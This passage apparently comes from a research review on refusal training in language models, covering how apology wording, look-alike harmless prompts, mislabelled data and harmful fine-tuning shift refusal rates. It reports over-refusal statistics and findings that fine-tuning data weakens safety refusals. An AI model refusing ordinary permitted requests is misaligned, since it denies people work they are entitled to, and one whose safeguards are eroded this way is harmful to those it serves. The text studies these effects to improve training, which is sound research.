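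The wording of refusals also affects how often a model refuses harmless prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts. When the safe responses began with a stock apology and then gave a reason, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of harmless prompts on XSTest. When the apology was removed and the reason kept, it complied with 71%. Removing the apology left compliance with harmful prompts at 2% on one test but raised it from 2% to 6% on another. A stock apology is the same in every refusal, so a model can learn to produce it without learning much about what makes a request harmful.

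Training a model to answer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones can limit the spread of refusals, as correct medical answers did for bad advice. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), over-refusal stayed strong when general harmless examples were added, but fell when the harmless examples contained the same triggers as the harmful prompts. The gains can be modest, however. When *Discern Truth from Falsehood* added answered prompts from XSTest to the training data, Qwen2.5-7B still refused 26% of the prompts in that set, so it had not fitted all its correct labels.

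Errors in the other direction can weaken refusals. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025), Llama-3-8B's harmfulness score rose from 2.2 to 16.2 when harmful examples made up 10% of its fine-tuning data, and to 71.3 when they made up half. Harmless data can also have this effect if it trains a model to answer prompts it initially refuses. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Offset Learning* that such training weakens safety only when the initial refusals are strong and no narrow shortcut explains the labels. If a shortcut exists, the model can learn a limited exception and leave its other refusals mostly intact. They tested these two conditions with one run per setting, so only the large differences are reliable.

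### Similar prompts with conflicting refusal labels

All these refusal experiments use labels that are either consistent or wrong in one direction. Disagreement between labellers produces inconsistent labels, where some prompts on a topic are refused and very similar ones are answered for no good reason. Researchers do not seem to have deliberately varied this inconsistency and measured its effect on new prompts.

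Training pipelines often remove such inconsistency before anyone can study it. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) sampled four replies from a model to each of a set of harmless prompts that resembled attacks. The model refused in 17.5% of replies. The paper kept a prompt if at least one reply answered it, and trained only on an answer. About 9% of prompts got four refusals. Fewer than 0.1% would have done so if refusals were independent, so the refusals were concentrated on particular prompts.

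Random flips in a refusal dataset also might not cancel out. Suppose each label in the mix of 20,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful prompts had a 5% chance of being wrong. About 1,000 ordinary prompts would then carry a refusal, but only about 50 harmful prompts would carry an answer. More than half of all the refusals would be mistakes. These mistaken refusals would cover unrelated subjects, which should stop the model from learning a false rule about any one subject, but they would all push it towards refusing.

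The test proposed earlier for hostile prompts, with flipped labels and saved checkpoints, could also settle whether this matters. One version would scatter the errors at random, and another would concentrate the same number on one topic or one labeller's prompts. Researchers would need to test every checkpoint on close rewordings of the mislabelled prompts, other prompts on the same topic, and unrelated questions. An average over ordinary prompts would not be enough, because the models trained on insecure code passed that kind of test but failed when the prompts resembled their training data.
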